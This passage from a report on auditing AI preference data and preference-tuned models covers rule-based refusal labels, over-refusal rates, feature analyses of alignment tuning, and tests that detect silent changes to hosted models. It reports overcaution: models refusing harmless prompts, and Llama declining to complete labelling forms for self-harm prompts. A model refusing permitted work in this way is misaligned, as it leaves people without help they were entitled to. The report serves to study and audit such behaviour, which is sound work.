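1. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, fills in a form of ten attributes. Six describe the prompt: its topic, whether it has an educational, historical or fictional framing, and whether it asks for a method or for ordered steps. Four describe the answer: whether it mainly refuses, gives useful information, adds caveats or points to sources of help.
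2. Eight hand-written rules turn the attributes into a verdict on each answer.
3. A fixed ranking compares the two verdicts. From best to worst, they are helpful compliance, justified refusal, partial compliance, unjustified refusal and harmful compliance. A pair gets no label if the verdicts tie or no rule applies to one of the answers.

Both answers share one description of the prompt, so the labeller can't treat a request as innocent when judging one answer and dangerous when judging the other. An auditor with the stored attributes, rules and ranking can recompute every label without running a language model.

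In the first pair in the dataset, a user supplied a passage and asked for examples of boring and entertaining advertising by attorneys. Answer A discussed the contrast, while answer B declined to analyse legal advertising. Llama labelled the topic as benign, A as giving useful information and B as a refusal. The rules rank a useful answer on a benign topic as 4 (helpful compliance) and a refusal on a benign topic as 1 (unjustified refusal), so A wins. Llama also labelled the framing as historical, which an auditor might dispute, but framing has no effect when the topic is benign.

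Lyu and Rahmani also used a logic-checking program to confirm that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same attributes. No rule applies to 476 of the 5,120 possible combinations of attributes.

### A reproducible label can still be wrong

Lyu and Rahmani stress that recomputing a label confirms how the labeller reached it but doesn't show that it is correct. Suppose a student writing a history essay asks why a famous poisoning went undetected. The topic is sensitive, but the framing is educational and the student hasn't asked for instructions. Under the rules, a useful answer is helpful compliance and a refusal is unjustified, so the answer is preferred. If Llama wrongly records that the student asked for ordered steps, the same answer becomes harmful compliance and the refusal becomes justified, so the refusal is preferred. An auditor who recomputed that label would get the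 same wrong result.

Llama often made this kind of mistake. Six people described 200 prompts using the same attributes, and 182 of those prompts had both a valid output from Llama and a clear human verdict on ordered steps. In 43 of the 182, Llama recorded a request for steps when most of the people saw none. It never missed a request that most of them saw. The study doesn't measure how many finished labels such errors reversed, and nobody checked the four answer attributes against human judgement.

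Llama responded to eight of the 200 prompts with a refusal or a message of support instead of filling in the form. All eight were among the 22 harmful prompts about self-harm, so more than a third of that group failed even though the overall success rate was 96%. A prompt without a valid form gets no label, so a safety dataset built this way could lose many of its most sensitive examples. The training data here lost none, because Llama completed the form for every prompt.

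The rules also contain debatable judgements. One rule counts any useful answer to a sensitive request for instructions as harmful compliance, even if the answer offers a safe alternative. An auditor can use the record to find that rule and object to it, but not to determine whether the objection is right.

### What happened after training on the labels

Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B with DPO on 465 labelled pairs. In 373 pairs, a helpful answer ranked above an unjustified refusal, and in 90, a justified refusal ranked above harmful compliance. Averaged over five seeds, the trained model refused 40.82% of 1,319 harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones and 84.98% of 655 toxic prompts. These rates come from one model trained on one set of labels, so they don't show that the labels improved its behaviour. About 70% of the answers to harmless prompts reached the length limit, so an answer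 that wasn't a refusal may still have been incomplete.

In a further comparison, the same Llama model judged each answer directly. Its verdicts favored one answer in 443 of the 465 pairs, matching the rule-based label in 350 and reversing it in 93. The study doesn't establish which label was right in those 93.

The researchers then trained Gemma separately on each set of labels for the 443 pairs. It refused 40.5% of the harmless prompts after training on the rule-based labels and 45.6% after training on the judge's. Refusals of toxic prompts were almost the same, at 85.0% and 84.8%. The result seems to favour the rule-based labels, though the rule-based labeller had selected the pairs and the researchers designed the comparison after seeing their main results. It is stronger evidence that labels matter, since reversing about a fifth of them changed the refusal rate on harmless prompts by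 five percentage points.

An auditor should also check what the training software does with the pairs, because the stored file can look correct even when the software cuts off part of each answer. Without a correction to the format, the software in this study would have removed the first tokens of every answer, where refusals usually begin.

The records make labels easier to trace, but Lyu and Rahmani did not test whether human auditors find more mistakes with them.

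### Finding what an existing dataset rewards

Most preference datasets have no such records, so an auditor has to infer what the labels reward. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this without choosing the traits in advance. They turn both answers in a pair into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtract one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, then breaks each difference down into about four recognisable features from a set of 32. A language model names the features from examples, and a regression estimates how each one affects an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

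These are some of the results from four datasets:

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists or bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests | −14 |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
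| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |

LMArena's users penalised refusals, often in favour of an unsafe answer, while the HH-RLHF annotators penalised answers that complied with violent or illegal requests. A developer who mixes the two datasets therefore trains on conflicting preferences about refusal.

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, start with a list of traits instead. A language model marks which answer in each pair shows a trait more, and the toolkit compares those marks with people's choices:

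$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}$$

Here $\kappa$ is agreement beyond chance, from −1 to 1, and relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more than the other. On data from Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena), the strength was +0.10 for confident statements, −0.05 for acknowledging limitations or uncertainty, and −0.05 for refusing. These results support the older evidence in section 5 that raters dislike expressions of doubt.

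An auditor who looks only at strength could overlook a strong dislike of something uncommon, such as refusal. Refusal has a strength of only −0.05, but refusals are fairly rare. Movva and colleagues found the refusal feature in 16% of LMArena pairs, and multiplying that share by their change of −0.31 also gives about −0.05. The two studies used different samples and methods, so the close match is partly luck.

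Both methods find correlations, which are easy to misread. In a dataset called Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. That is a more likely explanation than a dislike of environmental concerns, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A model trained on the dataset could still learn to avoid the subject where it does matter. The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their analysis can't show whether the labels reward false facts.

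Changing the labels is a more direct test. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, choosing the pairs with the strongest contrast between a refusal and unsafe content, and trained a reward model on the changed data. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its other scores didn't measurably fall. They didn't tune a chat model, so the effect of the reversed labels on H is unknown.

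An earlier method, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), uses language models to turn preferences into readable principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences, including the unsafe ones in LMArena that the earlier method missed. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) uses an independent reward model to check whether the chosen answer scores higher. The model often disagreed with the GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback. But reward models can overvalue jargon and vagueness, so a disagreement is a reason to read the pair before deciding whether to reverse its label.

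An auditor needs to examine the trained model as well as the data, because even a complete audit of the data isn't enough to predict what a particular model will learn. In the Arabic study, the same pairs lowered refusals in Qwen and raised them in Llama.

### What the weights can reveal

An auditor who has the weights from before and after tuning can run the paired tests from section 7 on prompts the developer has never seen. The auditor can also use a file fingerprint to confirm that the tested model is the one in the record, and remove an adapter to see which behaviour depends on it. The auditor can't tell from the weights alone why the behaviour changed, because the same billions of numbers hold the model's knowledge, language skills and preferences.

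Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, tried to make part of that change readable. They froze two small Gemma-2 models and used sparse autoencoders to translate one layer's activity into named features. They then used SimPO and preference pairs from UltraFeedback to train an adapter that could strengthen or weaken those features. A language model sorted the features by their descriptions, labeling some "alignment" (ideas such as honesty and safety) and others "style" (formatting and punctuation).

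The researchers then stopped the adapter from changing each group and measured the preference loss again:

| Condition | Loss, 2-billion-parameter model | Loss, 9-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| With the full adapter | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Adapter without alignment features | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Adapter without style features | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Adapter without either group | 5.45 | 4.10 |

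In the smaller model, disabling the style features undid 58% of the improvement, while disabling the alignment features undid 1%. In the larger model, the figures were 21% and 6%. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation uses presentation as a substitute for quality. The smaller model's results support this well, but in the larger model more than half of the improvement remained with both groups disabled, so much of it came from features in neither group.

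The analysis explains how this adapter reduced the loss, but an auditor can't assume that ordinary tuning works the same way, because the adapter badly damaged both models. The larger model's score on school maths fell from 75.7% to zero, and its win rate in open-ended writing fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. A version of the same model with fully tuned weights scored 77.8% on the maths.

The feature names are also approximate. The sorting model's labels matched human labels only moderately to fairly well, and some "style" features seem to affect more than style. When the researchers trained a new adapter for the smaller model without style features, its maths score fell from 7.1% to 2.0%. Its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.1% to 60.1%, while the larger model's rose by less than a point. An auditor could use such an analysis to decide what to test, and then rely on the test results. For instance,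 they could test whether a profile has made answers better formatted but no more accurate.

### When only the answers are visible

Customers and outside researchers usually see only a model's answers, so they can compare a model before and after a change only if someone saved answers from the earlier version. This was possible with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick because the Chatbot Arena team had released answers from an experimental version that was no longer available. Findeis and colleagues gave the public version the same prompts. The experimental version was more verbose in nearly every pair (strength 0.97) and more enthusiastic (0.95), but the two barely differed in acknowledging uncertainty.

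Before comparing versions, an auditor has to notice that the model has changed, even if its name hasn't. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers from hosted Llama models with answers from Meta's published weights. In summer 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves a model) gave a different distribution of answers.

Checking more often requires a cheaper test. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly send the single letter "x" and request one token of output, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers average them over several requests. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are token $i$'s average log-probabilities in two periods and $n$ is the number of tokens observed, the difference is

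$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i - \bar b_i\right|$$

To check whether chance could explain $S$, the auditor randomly shuffles the requests between the two periods many times and recalculates $S$ after each shuffle. If only 1% of the shuffles produce an $S$ as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Hourly monitoring would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the method of Gao and colleagues. In tests on small models, the cheaper method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA changes were hard to detect with every method, which is a serious limitation because many preference profiles are LoRA adapters. At the usual 5% threshold, 8,760 hourly tests a year on an unchanged model would also produce about 438 false alarms, so an auditor needs a stricter threshold or a repeat test.

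Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. For the rest, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. If the two tokens' scores differ by $d$ and the temperature is $T$, the leading token's probability, ignoring all others, is

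$$\sigma(d/T)$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens that tie for the highest score each have a probability of 50%. If a small change to the model raises one score by 0.03, that token's probability rises to about 95%. At a temperature of 1, it would rise only to 50.7%. The researchers found suitable prompts by sending each random text three times at the lowest temperature and keeping those that produced more than one token. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial services they tested. Later monitoring cost about a thirtieth as much as existing methods that use only the answers.

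### What a detected change cannot prove

These tests can show that something has changed, but not that preference tuning caused the change. A new system prompt, lower numerical precision, different graphics processors or a routing error can also change the output. In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic worsened Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks. At their peak, they affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. The same year, changed system prompts caused three incidents with Grok on X. An auditor who saw only the altered answers could have mistaken either problem for a new preference profile.

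A negative result isn't conclusive either. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when another model supplied only a fifth of the answers, Gao and colleagues' test did little better than chance at detecting the substitution. Differences in the software running the model could also cause false results. Providers might serve different versions for different types of query. If a profile is active only for certain users or under a particular system prompt, a test from an ordinary account could miss it.

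After detecting a change, an auditor can test refusals, confidence and tone to find out how the change affects users. To link the change to preference tuning, the auditor needs evidence from the provider, such as dated weights, training logs and the system prompts used before and after. Without that evidence, the auditor should report that the service's behaviour changed, without naming a cause.

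### What access and independence an audit needs

The access an auditor needs depends on which claim in the profile record is in question. For Plain Answers 2, the requests could be:

| Claim to check | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| The charity followed its labelling rule | The pairs, the rule, the advisers' individual choices and the discarded pairs |
| The chatbot uses the tested model | File fingerprints for the base model and adapter, and a way to check what the live service is running |
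| Needless refusals fell without a large loss of safety | Both versions of the model, the system prompt, and freedom to use new prompts and another judge |
| The preference pairs caused the change | The items above, the settings, and enough computing time to retrain with selected labels reversed or pairs removed |

*Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits*, a 2024 conference paper by Casper and colleagues, seems right about the last claim in the table, because an auditor can't use answers alone to separate the effect of the preference pairs from everything else that affects the service. But answers may be enough to support a complaint that a chatbot flatters its users, because an auditor can document harmful behaviour without knowing which training stage produced it.

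To protect private conversations and trade secrets, the auditor could inspect the pairs on a secure machine, with no right to copy them. The auditor could then publish the methods, the results and any limits on access. If the developer supplies only a sample of the pairs, the auditor should choose the sample, because the developer could otherwise leave out the most embarrassing ones.

Independence also means that the developer doesn't control the result. The auditor should choose the test prompts, keep some of them secret until testing, and be free to publish unfavourable findings after removing dangerous details. The auditor shouldn't have helped to build the profile. The developer may have to pay for the audit, but the fee shouldn't depend on the profile passing.

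The auditor's tools should also be somewhat independent of each other and of the models they assess. In the recorded-derivations study, Llama both filled in the forms and acted as the comparison judge, so some of the agreement between the forms and the judgments may reflect shared mistakes. Findeis and colleagues used a Gemini model to assess several model families, including Gemini. They checked for favouritism and found a small effect that didn't change their broad results. An auditor can reduce this risk by using judges from different developers and having people label a sample of the answers without knowing which version produced them.
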